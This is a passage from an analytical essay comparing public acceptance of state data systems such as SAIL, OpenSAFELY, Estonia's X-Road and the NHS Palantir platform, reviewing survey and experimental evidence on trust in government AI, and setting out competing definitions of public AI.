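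The NHS has a reasonable case for the platform. Hospitals had been running waiting lists from separate systems and spreadsheets, which can leave operating theatres empty. Under the contract, Palantir may process data only on the NHS's instructions and cannot sell it or use it for its own purposes. A different company, IQVIA, supplies the technology that protects patients' identities when data moves between systems. Most of the platform's work helps hospitals treat their own patients, so it is closer than care.data was to what people expect when they talk to a doctor.

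Opponents care mainly about who runs the software. Palantir built its business on work for American intelligence agencies and the military, and it also works for US immigration enforcement. Its co-founder Peter Thiel said in 2023 that the British people's affection for the NHS was a case of "Stockholm syndrome". The company entered the NHS in March 2020 with a £1 contract for a Covid-19 data store, so it had years of experience there before it competed for a larger contract. Critics fear that leaving Palantir would be expensive for the NHS, and a ban on selling data does not reduce that risk. In 2025 the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted to oppose the company's role.

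NHS England hurt its own case by first publishing the contract with most of the pages blacked out. It also says that the national opt-out does not apply to the platform, because the data either serves patients' own care or does not identify them. This may well be legally correct, but a patient who trusts her hospital and distrusts Palantir cannot accept one without the other.

Most of the evidence that the platform works comes from the NHS itself, which credits it with many additional operations and faster discharges. These figures usually compare a hospital before and after it adopted the software, but hospitals were also getting money and staff to reduce their waiting lists during that period. A fair test would compare hospitals that adopted the platform with similar ones that kept their old systems. Some of those exist, because several NHS organisations, including Greater Manchester's,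 were reluctant to switch, saying their own tools already did more.

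## State data systems that kept public acceptance

Historians, courts and inquiries studied OGAS, Cybersyn, care.data, Robodebt and the Dutch risk model because something had gone wrong with them. Comparing only failures can reveal what they had in common, but not whether a shared feature caused them, because systems that run without controversy may have the same feature.

Studying only the state data systems that failed can't show whether systems that keep a central copy of people's records fail more often than others. Suppose a country has 100 systems and ten fail, eight of which kept a central copy. If 72 of the 90 surviving systems also keep one, the two kinds of system fail equally often (8 of 80 and 2 of 20). If only 36 of the survivors keep one, systems with a central copy fail about five times as often (8 of 44 against 2 of 56).

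A few accepted systems are not enough to estimate these rates either, but they can rule out simple explanations. If people accept a system that keeps a central copy of the data, a central copy alone does not make a system fail.

### Wales and Scotland

Wales has a close counterpart to care.data in the SAIL Databank, which Swansea University set up in 2007 with Welsh Government funding to hold health records for research. It now also holds data on education, housing and other services. *An audio-visual resource to improve transparency in SAIL Databank’s data access process* reports that it covers about 85 per cent of primary care records and all secondary care records.

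*A Profile of the SAIL Databank on the UK Secure Research Platform* (Jones, Ford and colleagues, 2019) describes how a GP record enters the databank. The GP practice splits the record in two. It sends the patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number to an NHS body, which finds the patient in a register of the Welsh population and replaces these identifiers with a code. It sends the diagnoses and prescriptions directly to Swansea University, where staff join them to the code, the patient's gender and week of birth, and the area of about 1,500 people where the patient lives. Neither organisation receives both the identifiers and the diagnoses. Under care.data, one national body would have received both.

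Researchers analyse the data through a remote desktop. They can normally take out only results, such as tables and graphs, and only after a senior analyst has checked that these do not identify anyone. Companies have no direct access and must work with SAIL or another public body. Jones and colleagues accept that someone could still recognise a person by combining enough details, a risk that care.data also had.

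An independent panel must approve every project that uses the SAIL Databank in Wales. SAIL's *Information Governance* lists the British Medical Association as a panel member, so the doctors' union, whose English members resisted care.data, helps decide which Welsh projects go ahead. Members of the public also sit on the panel. Some come from SAIL's advisory Consumer Panel, which SAIL did not set up until 2011, four years after the databank opened.

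Patients can opt out by telling their GP. By 2019 about 800 people had done so, fewer than 0.025 per cent of the population. In December 2017, England's rate of type 2 objections was nearly 100 times as high.

Researchers value the SAIL databank. More than 1,200 had registered by 2019, and they had used it in over 300 projects. One project found that flare-ups of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, last at most a month, so doctors had no reason to make patients wait three months for certain drugs. By June 2020 SAIL was supporting nearly two thirds of active British projects on COVID-19, according to SAIL Databank (2021). But these figures measure demand from researchers, not patients.

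Scotland concentrated on the rules for using records. Laurie, Ainsworth and colleagues (2015), in *On moving targets and magic bullets*, credit the Scottish Health Informatics Programme (SHIP) with matching scrutiny to risk. A request for regional totals, for example, would need less checking than one for the records of people with a rare disease. National bodies held the records, and from 1991 a Privacy Advisory Committee advised two of the largest bodies on how to use them. A single panel for public benefit and privacy has since taken over. Carter and colleagues noted that the Scottish system, unlike care.data, grew out of public consultation.

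Laurie and colleagues defend the use of panels. They argue that consent is nearly always a single event that gives patients no real power except to refuse, whereas a panel can weigh the merits and risks of each project. This is a fair criticism of consent, but most of the patients a panel acts for have never heard of it. The evidence that Scottish patients approve is thin, and is mainly that they have not revolted as patients in England did.

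### Sending the code to the records

OpenSAFELY, which Oxford University's Bennett Institute developed for the NHS during the pandemic, lets researchers study patients' records without handling them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to need hospital treatment for COVID-19. She writes her program using dummy data, invented records laid out like real ones. The platform then runs the finished program where the real records are stored, according to its website. She sees only the resulting tables and graphs, which must not contain identifiable information (Bennett Institute, 2024).

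Patient records analysed through OpenSAFELY never leave the GPs' own computer systems, according to NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*. A practice with legitimate concerns can switch off access, as Clifton Rise Family Practice tells its patients. GPs had no right to do this under care.data.

OpenSAFELY lets anyone follow what researchers are doing. Its *Event log* lists each request with the project, the researcher's name, the time and the outcome, including failures. On 12 September 2025, it showed that a University of Bristol project on events following COVID-19 had finished 836 of its 896 jobs. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code, so other researchers can check how the records were used. Few patients could read this code, and they cannot see from the log whether a study included them. Publishing the log and code helps patients mainly because journalists, campaigners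 and rival researchers can check them on patients' behalf.

The best evidence of acceptance comes from three citizens' juries in 2021. Each spent 36 hours over eight days hearing about three data systems from the pandemic, according to the University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing*. At least 87 per cent of jurors broadly supported each system, but 77 per cent were "very much in support" of OpenSAFELY, compared with 38 per cent for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, which had brought Palantir into the health service.

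Jurors worried about a lack of transparency in some of the systems, and most thought OpenSAFELY the most transparent. This may explain its lead, but *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* (NIHR ARC Greater Manchester) notes that jurors also heard evidence about the organisations behind each system. Some may have preferred a university to Palantir. OpenSAFELY's witness was its own policy lead (Bennett Institute, 2021), which may have helped it, though the other systems had witnesses too.

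OpenSAFELY won this support even though the government had barely consulted the public before an emergency notice opened confidential records to the pandemic response (Laverty et al., 2024, *The power and promise of transparency*). People may forgive this in an emergency but still expect to be consulted in normal times.

In February 2026, the Bennett Institute invited applications to use OpenSAFELY for research on subjects other than COVID-19, and wrote that the platform had earned the trust of citizens' juries, among others (Bennett Institute, 2026). But those juries had judged a response to the pandemic. According to Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, the platform has since added data from NHS talking therapies, which patients may well consider more private than a COVID-19 test.

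### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has used X-Road for everyday administration since 2001. Each agency keeps its own register, with no central database, and requests the facts it needs from other agencies. Nortal, a software company, gives the example of an agency that needs someone's address. The agency's server sends a signed, encrypted request to the population register's server, which checks the requester's identity and returns the address. Both sides log the exchange, and the person does not have to supply her address again.

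According to Nortal's count, 67 per cent of requests between December 2025 and May 2026 went from one government agency to another, and 13 per cent came from businesses querying the state.

The logs were of little use to citizens at first. As late as 2018, NIIS, the institute that develops X-Road's software, wrote that people who wanted to know who had used their data had to ask the owner of each register separately. The data tracker, which opened on the state's web portal in 2017, was meant to solve this. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2020), it lists which organisation looked at a person's data, when and why.

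Some users of the tracker soon found that doctors they had not visited had apparently looked them up. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that when a doctor opened a patient's file, the software also fetched the details of close relatives, which was illegal. The data protection inspectorate credited the tracker with revealing the problem and said the institutions concerned were already improving their systems.

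But the tracker covers only 22 databases, because agencies can choose whether to join. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend it to about 300, including those used by the police (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026). Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026) write in the bill's official explanation, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, that people trust the state less because they lack a simple overview.

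Estonians' trust faced its most serious test in 2017, over the identity card they use to log in to online services and sign documents. In August, experts discovered a flaw in the chips of about 800,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). In theory, an attacker could work out a card's secret key from its public one and sign documents as the card's owner. The official warning channels had failed, and Estonia learned of the problem from an international group of researchers, according to the Authority's own review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

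On 3 November 2017 the Estonian police suspended the certificates that let 760,000 ID cards work online, because of a security flaw. Owners could renew the certificates from a home computer. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that they had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March 2018, or 95 per cent of those in electronic use. The authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

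Estonia repaired the cards efficiently and published what it had learned, though it had left them in use for more than two months. The renewals are weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because someone who had lost faith in the card would probably have renewed it anyway. It gave access to nearly 5,000 services, and paper was no longer an acceptable alternative for most of them. Using these services also does not mean accepting everything the state does with computers, since many Estonians have doubts about government AI.

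Estonians have also had reason to object to how officials use their data. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, who checks whether laws and officials respect the constitution, found that authorities had been obtaining bank data through a new enforcement register without a proper legal basis. They had sent banks tens of thousands of queries since the previous year, according to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*. That summer the justice minister cut off bank-data access for the financial intelligence unit, which investigates money laundering. Parliament approved rules for restoring it only in October 2026, and the finance minister called the interruption disproportionate, as Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports.

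The same month, the justice ministry suspended the police and the security service's access to the enforcement register because they had missed a deadline to join the data tracker, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). Australian officials kept Robodebt going for almost five years after lawyers first warned against it, whereas an Estonian minister who received a similar warning stopped the financial intelligence unit's queries within months. Stopping the queries somewhat hindered the unit's investigations.

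### Five features compared

| System | Central copy of records | Access for companies | What people could see | Benefit to the individual | Power to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS | Planned | None | Some data, for authorised workers | Indirect | Not its main purpose |
| Cybersyn | Factory figures | None | Very little | Indirect | None over citizens |
| care.data | Planned | Planned, with approval | A leaflet about the scheme | Indirect | None |
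| Robodebt | Matched tax and welfare records | Private debt collectors | A letter, once it had found a mismatch | None | Yes |
| Dutch risk model | Benefit claims | None known | Almost nothing until 2021 | Little | Yes, through officials |
| SAIL | Yes | Only with a public partner | Notices and case studies | Indirect | None |
| SHIP | Held by national bodies | Subject to approval | The approval process | Indirect | None |
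| OpenSAFELY | No new copy | No records handed over | Every job and its code | Indirect | None |
| X-Road | No | Businesses can query the state | Queries to 22 databases | Direct | Yes, through agencies that use it |

SAIL also holds a central copy, so having one does not by itself explain care.data's failure. SAIL and OpenSAFELY mostly help future patients, so a lack of direct benefit does not explain it either. Nor does the power to penalise people, since care.data had no more of it than they do.

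A clearer difference between care.data and SAIL is access for companies. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, another English scheme with commercial plans, was meant to link GP records to hospital data, genetic information and even a supermarket's loyalty cards, and to sell the service to drug companies and firms outside health care, but it stalled (van Staa et al.). This fits the pattern, but one more failure cannot show how often such plans succeed. Businesses also use X-Road, but with little apparent protest, perhaps because customers expect a company to look up a fact when serving them.

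People probably demand more of a system that can be used to penalise them, but they can still accept it. Estonia's worst recent dispute was about investigators and bank accounts. The Chancellor of Justice has also criticised the financial intelligence unit's plan to search combined state registers for signs of money laundering, because nobody had assessed whether the plan was proportionate.

Visible data use best distinguishes the systems that kept public acceptance from those that failed. Before the harm or controversy began, people could not easily find out how officials were using their data in any of the failed systems. OpenSAFELY and the Estonian tracker make this much easier to find out. SAIL offers far less visibility, yet patients seem to accept it. With only nine systems, some feature was likely to separate the two groups by chance. Population size and speed of rollout could also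 explain the difference, since Wales, Scotland and Estonia have much smaller populations than England, and SAIL grew over many years while care.data was due to start almost everywhere at once.

### Accepted, or little noticed

Fewer than one in 4,000 people in Wales had opted out of SAIL by 2019, but this may be only because few had heard of it. If one person in 50 knew about SAIL, the opt-out rate among them could have been as high as 1.25 per cent (0.025 per cent ÷ 0.02), about the same as in the English districts with the fewest objections. The low rate would be strong evidence of consent if everyone had known about SAIL.

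Publicity can greatly increase opt-outs. They surged in 2021, during England's second attempt to collect GP records, after newspapers and campaigners explained how to object. SAIL has never faced a campaign on that scale. Jones and colleagues recognise that attitudes to data sharing depend partly on the media, and SAIL publishes case studies and consults its public panel. A survey of Welsh patients could give better evidence of public acceptance than either of these. Researchers would ask patients whether they had heard of SAIL, explain how it works, and then ask whether they wanted to opt out.

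Citizens' jurors learn about a data system before judging it, but after 36 hours of evidence they are no longer typical of the public. Their verdict on OpenSAFELY shows that informed people can accept the use of GP records without individual consent, although most of the patients whose records the system can search have never had it explained to them.

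## What surveys and experiments show about trust in government AI

Most people who answer a survey about government AI get a few sentences of explanation, whereas English citizens' jurors spent 36 hours studying the health data systems they judged. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people in its member countries to imagine how government agencies could use AI in the future. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that the agencies would achieve six good outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts answers of 6 or more as confident, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as not confident.

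| Outcome of government AI | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Somewhat more people were confident in AI's efficiency than in its safeguards, but fewer than half were confident in either. On average, 35 per cent were confident in none of the six outcomes, and 22 per cent were confident in five or six.

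The 35 per cent whom the OECD calls "very skeptical" gave no clearly positive answers, but they include people who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question as well as people who answered 0. The OECD therefore overstates their skepticism when it describes them as believing that none of the outcomes will happen. On human oversight, for example, 37 per cent of all respondents were confident and 36 per cent were not, which leaves about a quarter who were neutral or had no opinion.

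Scepticism also varied between groups. The OECD found that 41 per cent of people aged 50 or over were very sceptical, compared with 24 per cent of those under 30. The figure was 40 per cent among people who felt they might face discrimination and 37 per cent among those with money worries. These last two groups resemble the people the Dutch risk model selected and Robodebt billed, so a national average may understate opposition among the people a system would affect.

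People are a little more positive when asked about a specific use of AI. In another OECD survey, from 2024, 40 per cent thought that using AI to process applications for social programmes was good for users, 25 per cent thought it was bad and 30 per cent were unsure. But fewer than half, 44 per cent, were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit claims only when it was safe.

### Trusting people and trusting countries

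People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries where many people trust the government are not consistently more hopeful. The two findings are compatible, as an invented example shows:

- In country A, 70 per cent of people trust the government. Of those, 40 per cent are hopeful about its AI, and so are 15 per cent of the rest. Hopeful overall: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 15 = 32.5 per cent.
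- In country B, 40 per cent trust the government. Of those, 60 per cent are hopeful, and so are 25 per cent of the rest. Hopeful overall: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 25 = 39 per cent.

In both countries, people with more trust are more hopeful, but the country with less trust is more hopeful overall. Something other than trust, such as a country's press, laws or past experience with technology, must also affect how hopeful its people are.

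The link between individuals' trust in government and their hopes for AI is easier to explain. Half of the respondents had only a general idea of what AI is, and 8 per cent did not know the term. Someone who knows little about a technology can still have a firm opinion of the government that will use it, and will probably answer based on that opinion.

The OECD's statistical analysis supports this explanation. It compared people in the same country, controlling for age, education and knowledge of AI. Those who expected the government to regulate new technologies properly were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than those who did not. The difference was 0.39 for expecting the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions and 0.25 for expecting agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes. A country's record on emissions is almost no guide to its AI, yet expectations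 about emissions predicted people's confidence better than expectations about data use did. Much of what the survey measured is evidently general faith in the government's competence, a reading the OECD also considers plausible. If it is right, a good AI law might raise confidence by much less than 0.75 outcomes.

Good digital services don't guarantee optimism about AI. Estonians have used digital public services for over 20 years, but more than 40 per cent had low confidence in their government's use of AI. 33 per cent expected the government to regulate new technologies properly, compared with an OECD average of 42 per cent. The share who expected agencies to use their data only for legitimate purposes had fallen by at least five points since 2023.

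People in Switzerland and Korea were notably more hopeful. In Switzerland 60 per cent expected proper regulation, and in Korea 54 per cent did, up 12 points in two years. Together with the Estonian results, these figures suggest that people's confidence in their country's rules matters more than the country's experience with digital government, but three countries are too few to establish this. Finland also doesn't fit the pattern, since 56 per cent of Finns expected proper regulation and 79 per cent expected legitimate use of their data, yet they did not stand out as hopeful about AI.

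### Describing the same service in different ways

A survey like the OECD's can show who is sceptical, but not what would change their minds. To find that out, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a service and compare their reactions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran an experiment with 1,201 people in Britain, recruited online to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read about three tasks in random order: running the tax system, approving welfare benefits, and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each task, one version described human officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency. Three further versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph of warnings. One warned that the state would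 come to depend on AI and lose its own skills, another that people might not be able to fully challenge AI's decisions, and the third that AI was opaque and raised privacy concerns.

After each description, participants rated how far they trusted the government and how far they felt that people were losing control over its decisions.

| Description | Perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
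| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but its workings are opaque | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also made people feel less in control. Each of the three warnings lowered trust below the level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

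Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government gains trust from AI's early benefits, uses it more widely, then loses that trust as people learn about the drawbacks. This could happen, but the experiment did not follow anyone over time. It measured how people felt minutes after reading a paragraph written to worry them.

The experiment also favoured human officials, because no version described them as opaque or their decisions as hard to challenge, although tax inspectors can be opaque and Dutch parents found a benefits office's decisions very hard to challenge. The results are therefore much better evidence of how people react to warnings about AI than of whether they mind the same fault more in a computer than in a person. Describing AI with its benefits raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, and adding the warning about dependence raised it by another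 0.93, more than 70 per cent of the combined effect.

Three quite different warnings also had almost the same effect. People did understand the warnings. In an earlier trial with 301 people, those who read that decisions were hard to challenge were much less likely to believe they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. But if people were weighing particular safeguards, we would expect losing a right to appeal to matter more, or less, than the state's dependence on a supplier. Participants may simply have reacted to the news that something was wrong.

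The experiment did not test whether a safeguard would restore trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, suggests, based on a Belgian online experiment, that more human involvement and a right of appeal could improve people's views. It also cites a 2024 survey in Portugal in which transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in government AI.

The effect of one safeguard may depend on another, and *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) sets out why for job applications. An appeal, which gives an applicant a voice, and an opt-out, which gives her an exit, should both matter more to her if a person with authority can act on them. Alternatively, an appeal could matter most when no person is otherwise involved, because it brings one in. A bias audit should matter less to her than an appeal or an opt-out,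 since it does not reopen her case.

The same reasoning applies to a benefit claim, but people can't tell from a short description whether a safeguard works. An accurate two-line summary of Robodebt in 2018, or of the Dutch checks, could have included human involvement and a right of appeal, which would probably have reassured participants in an experiment. They could not have known that the Australian officers applied an unlawful rule or that the Dutch courts would uphold a ruinous rule.

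### Public or company ownership

The surveys and experiments above do not test whether people prefer AI from a public body to AI from a company, a preference that supporters of public AI often assume. The OECD asked only about AI that government agencies use, whoever owns it, and Wuttke and colleagues did not vary the supplier.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment to study a related question, which AI rules people prefer. Participants choose between two proposals that vary at random in whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, whether the rules put safety or innovation first, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Because each feature varies independently, researchers can work out how much it affects the choice.

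People who want the government to regulate AI may not want it to own AI, just as most people want the state to inspect restaurants but few want it to run them. A direct test would describe the same benefits system each time and vary only whether a ministry, a university or a company had built it.

The closest evidence on how ownership affects trust is indirect. The English citizens' juries preferred Oxford University's OpenSAFELY to the NHS data store that involved Palantir, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of ownership. Objections to Palantir may also reflect concerns about that company more than about companies in general.

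### The Dutch scandal and the fall in trust

Surveys about an actual scandal avoid the problem of asking people about imagined systems, but they make it harder to identify what caused a change in trust. The polling firm I&O Research questioned 1,448 people for the newspaper NRC in March 2021, weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal. *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (Kanne and Driessen, 2021) reports that 71 per cent said the affair had damaged their trust in the government, and 51 per cent said the same of the handling of gas drilling in Groningen, which had caused earthquakes.

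Yet trust in members of parliament had risen from 43 per cent in 2018 to 49 per cent, and trust in ministers from 45 to 49 per cent. The pandemic at first boosted trust in government, which may have hidden the damage. Many people probably also used the question to express anger. Only 54 per cent said they knew the substance of the affair, so at least 17 per cent of the sample reported losing trust over events they had only heard about.

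Party loyalty also affects such answers. When Kanne and Driessen asked about the government's handling of the pandemic, 88 per cent of voters for the right-wing opposition party Forum for Democracy said it had reduced their trust, compared with 8 per cent of voters for the prime minister's party.

Trust did fall steeply, from 69 per cent at the start of the pandemic to 29 per cent a year and a half later, according to van der Heijden and Oberman's *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*. That period included the parliamentary report on the scandal and the cabinet's resignation, but also lockdowns, an election and months of coalition talks. In an Ipsos poll reported by DutchNews.nl (2021), 72 per cent said the slow talks had reduced their confidence in national politics. Almost the same share blamed the benefits scandal in the earlier poll. People can blame both,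 so these percentages don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

Researchers can better isolate the effect of a scandal if it breaks while a survey is under way, by comparing people interviewed in the days before the news with people interviewed in the days after. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their trust is probably due to the news. However, the method needs a sudden event and captures only the immediate reaction. The benefits scandal came out gradually over more than two years, and its climax coincided with the pandemic.

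Van der Meer and den Ridder (2025), in *Vertrouwen in de politiek*, attribute the low trust since 2021 to several causes. The benefits and gas scandals weakened belief in an impartial state, politicians failed to deliver on housing, nitrogen pollution and migration, and party quarrels left people feeling poorly represented. This is the most convincing account of the timing, but they do not estimate how much of the low trust is due to the benefits scandal alone.

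People also blamed some institutions more than others. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*, 25 per cent had confidence in the House of Representatives in late 2022, compared with almost 80 per cent in the judiciary. The highest administrative court had long upheld the all-or-nothing rule, but evidently most people either did not know this or did not hold it against judges as a whole. In 2025, 25 per cent still trusted the House, while 47 per cent trusted civil servants (Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*).

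### What benefit recipients thought

Since 2010, the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, has asked recipients to grade its work, with 10 as the best grade. It also asks intermediaries, such as nurseries, landlords and local councils. Its *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) gives the results, which reflect users' experience more closely than a national poll does.

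| Year | Average grade from recipients | Average grade from intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.47 | 6.48 |
| 2015 | 6.10 | 5.92 |
| 2019 | 6.64 | 6.80 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 6.51 |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 6.55 |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 7.05 |

The grades recipients gave the office fell by 0.61 points between 2019 and 2021, as the scandal became national news. That fits a loss of trust, but their grades had been almost as low in 2015, three years before the public learned of the scandal. Intermediaries' grades dropped by 0.74 in 2014. Problems other than the scandal can therefore lower the office's grades just as much.

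The recovery is uncertain too. Most of it came in 2024, when the survey question stopped mentioning the tax authority in the office's name. Some people may have given a better grade because they were no longer reminded of the organisation at the centre of the scandal. The office also measures trust more directly, through nine statements on matters such as its honesty, but it reworded many of them in 2024, so the scores before and after are not properly comparable.

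These surveys cover current recipients of four benefits, weighted equally, so the answers of families who receive childcare benefit count for only a quarter of the recipients' score. The surveys don't measure trust among the parents recognised as victims of the scandal. Most of those parents who seek further damages avoid the ministry's faster route, which is some evidence of how they feel.

### Australia's missing baseline

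Per Capita (2023), a think tank, noted that there was little empirical research on Robodebt's impact. Australian writers nonetheless often state as fact that the scheme destroyed trust. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* argues that it damaged trust in government, automation and the media, especially among people who depend on welfare. This argument is plausible, but it is not based on measurements of trust.

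The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) draws on more than 82,000 survey responses collected since March 2019. Robodebt began in 2015, so researchers cannot use the survey to compare trust before and after the first debt letters.

The later figures show no lasting collapse in trust. The 2024 edition of *Trust in Australian public services*, which followed the Royal Commission's report of July 2023, reported that trust was stable. In 2025, 62 per cent of people trusted federal public services and 12 per cent distrusted them, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results*.

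But a national average would barely change even if trust fell sharply among the victims. About 433,000 people had debts based on averaging, or about 2 per cent of Australia's roughly 20 million adults. If their trust fell by 30 percentage points and nobody else's changed, the national figure would fall by about 0.6 points. The 2024 survey had just over 11,000 respondents, so chance alone could move its result by nearly a point in either direction.

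A sample of that size should still include more than 200 people with such debts. If the commission asked respondents whether they had received one, it could compare the trust of those who had with that of other welfare recipients of similar age and income. People who received a debt may have trusted the government less beforehand, but the comparison would be much better evidence than the national trend.

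The damage could also have spread beyond the people who received letters. APS Reform's *Barriers and enablers to trust in Australian public services* found that poor service from one department affects how people see other departments, though they can tell them apart when asked. A Robodebt victim might therefore hesitate to use the tax office website, even if she had never had a problem with it.

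### Trust in systems that do not deserve it

None of these studies directly measures legitimacy. A person can expect AI to save the government money and still deny that it should decide who gets a benefit. Another may doubt that the AI will be fair but accept an elected government's right to try it. Answers to the OECD's six questions would show the first person's confidence about costs and the second's doubts about fairness, but not the first person's objection or the second's acceptance, which matter most for legitimacy.

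High trust is not always a good sign either. Van der Meer and den Ridder point out that the world's highest levels of political trust are mainly in countries such as China, Qatar and Azerbaijan. They describe the Dutch problem as a crisis of trustworthiness, because people lowered their trust in response to real failures. They want politicians to become more reliable and accountable. They are also cautious about citizens' assemblies, a popular remedy. These generally raise trust among participants, but there is no evidence that they raise a country's average level of trust.

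Both the public and experts can be unaware of facts that are available. The OECD writes that an algorithm led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 Dutch families. The algorithm had selected only about one in eight of the recognised victims, so a survey respondent who relied on the OECD's account would blame AI for too much of the scandal.

People can also keep trusting a system after learning of its faults. The Netherlands used electronic voting machines until activist hackers exposed their weaknesses in 2006. *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (2024), which is based on interviews, concludes that the machines were not trustworthy but that the revelations did little to change the public's view of them. One interviewee attributed this to the country's many parties, saying that every serious contender wins a seat in parliament, so nobody feels robbed of the election. If that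 is right, Dutch voters' trust did not depend on how well the machines counted votes.

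## Public AI since 2023 and the arguments over it

Governments mostly buy their software from companies, but in 2023 the computer scientists Vincent, Bau and colleagues asked whether governments could build AI themselves. Their paper, *An Alternative to Regulation*, used "public AI" to mean models that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Supporters have since applied the term to projects with little in common, so whether public AI is working depends a good deal on the definition.

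### Three definitions

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at an American university, has used two definitions of public AI in two years. The 2024 definition, quoted in Lockwood's *The National Security Case for Public AI*, covered the parts of the AI supply chain that the public provides, owns and operates, as well as regulation like that for public utilities. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) drops both the regulation and the requirement of public ownership. It includes any government effort to develop chips, cloud computing, models or applications, even one that consists of contracts with companies, but excludes open-source projects that no government backs.

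The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and campaigners, calls for public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods" in its *2024 Public AI White Paper*. A model that a government built and later sold to a company would not be a permanent public good.

Sieker and colleagues, writing for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also require a clear public purpose. They rank projects on a six-level scale because few meet every condition.

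| Level | Type of project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company releases open components | Meta's PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI |
| 2 | A company's platform also serves public goals | Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models |
| 3 | Publicly funded computers | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Publicly funded data and tools | Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open system trained on commercial computers | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |
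| 6 | Public data, models and computers | Spain's Alia |

The three definitions give different results for real projects. A ministry's use of a chatbot rented from OpenAI counts as public AI under Vanderbilt's later definition, but would score very low on the Bertelsmann scale. OLMo scores near the top of the scale, but Vanderbilt would exclude it unless a government backed it. The scale is the most useful of the three because it shows which part of a project is still private. But it does not measure whether anyone uses the result, and it has no obvious place for a secret model that a ministry runs on its own computers. Even the top level does not mean full independence, since the supercomputers used for Alia and its Swiss counterpart run on chips from the American company Nvidia.

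### Computing power

Public programmes differ most in what they supply. Some offer researchers computing time, while others publish data, build models, or give officials access to models that companies own.

| Programme | What it provides | Who runs it | Money | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Computing time, data and models | National Science Foundation | Mostly donated services | Researchers |
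| Empire AI, New York | A shared computing centre | A group of universities | More than $400 million at launch, public and private | The universities' researchers |
| AI gigafactories, EU | Very large data centres | Public–private partnerships | €20 billion fund, announced in 2025 | Companies and researchers |
| CalCompute, California | A public cloud, still to be designed when the law passed in 2025 | A state consortium to plan it | Dependent on later budgets | Researchers and others outside the big companies |
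| SEA-LION, Singapore | Language models for South-East Asia | AI Singapore, a national programme | Part of a S$70 million programme | Developers and public bodies |
| Apertus, Switzerland | A fully open language model | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | More than 10 million hours of chip time, plus grants | Anyone |
| USAi, United States | Access to company models | General Services Administration | Free to agencies | Federal staff |

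The American NAIRR pilot shows that a government can start quickly if companies help. Cloud firms such as AWS gave computing time, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. Sitaraman and Parek call this outsourced provision. They warn that it can strengthen companies that already dominate the market and leave officials with little understanding of the technology. Another weakness of relying on donations is that donors can stop giving.

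New York State pays for Empire AI but leaves the technical decisions largely to university scientists. The state put the computing centre in Buffalo, which has plentiful hydropower and is far from the wealth of New York City. Sitaraman and Parek think university networks like this are fairly easy to set up because the universities already exist, but doubt that the networks can rival companies unless political support lasts for many years.

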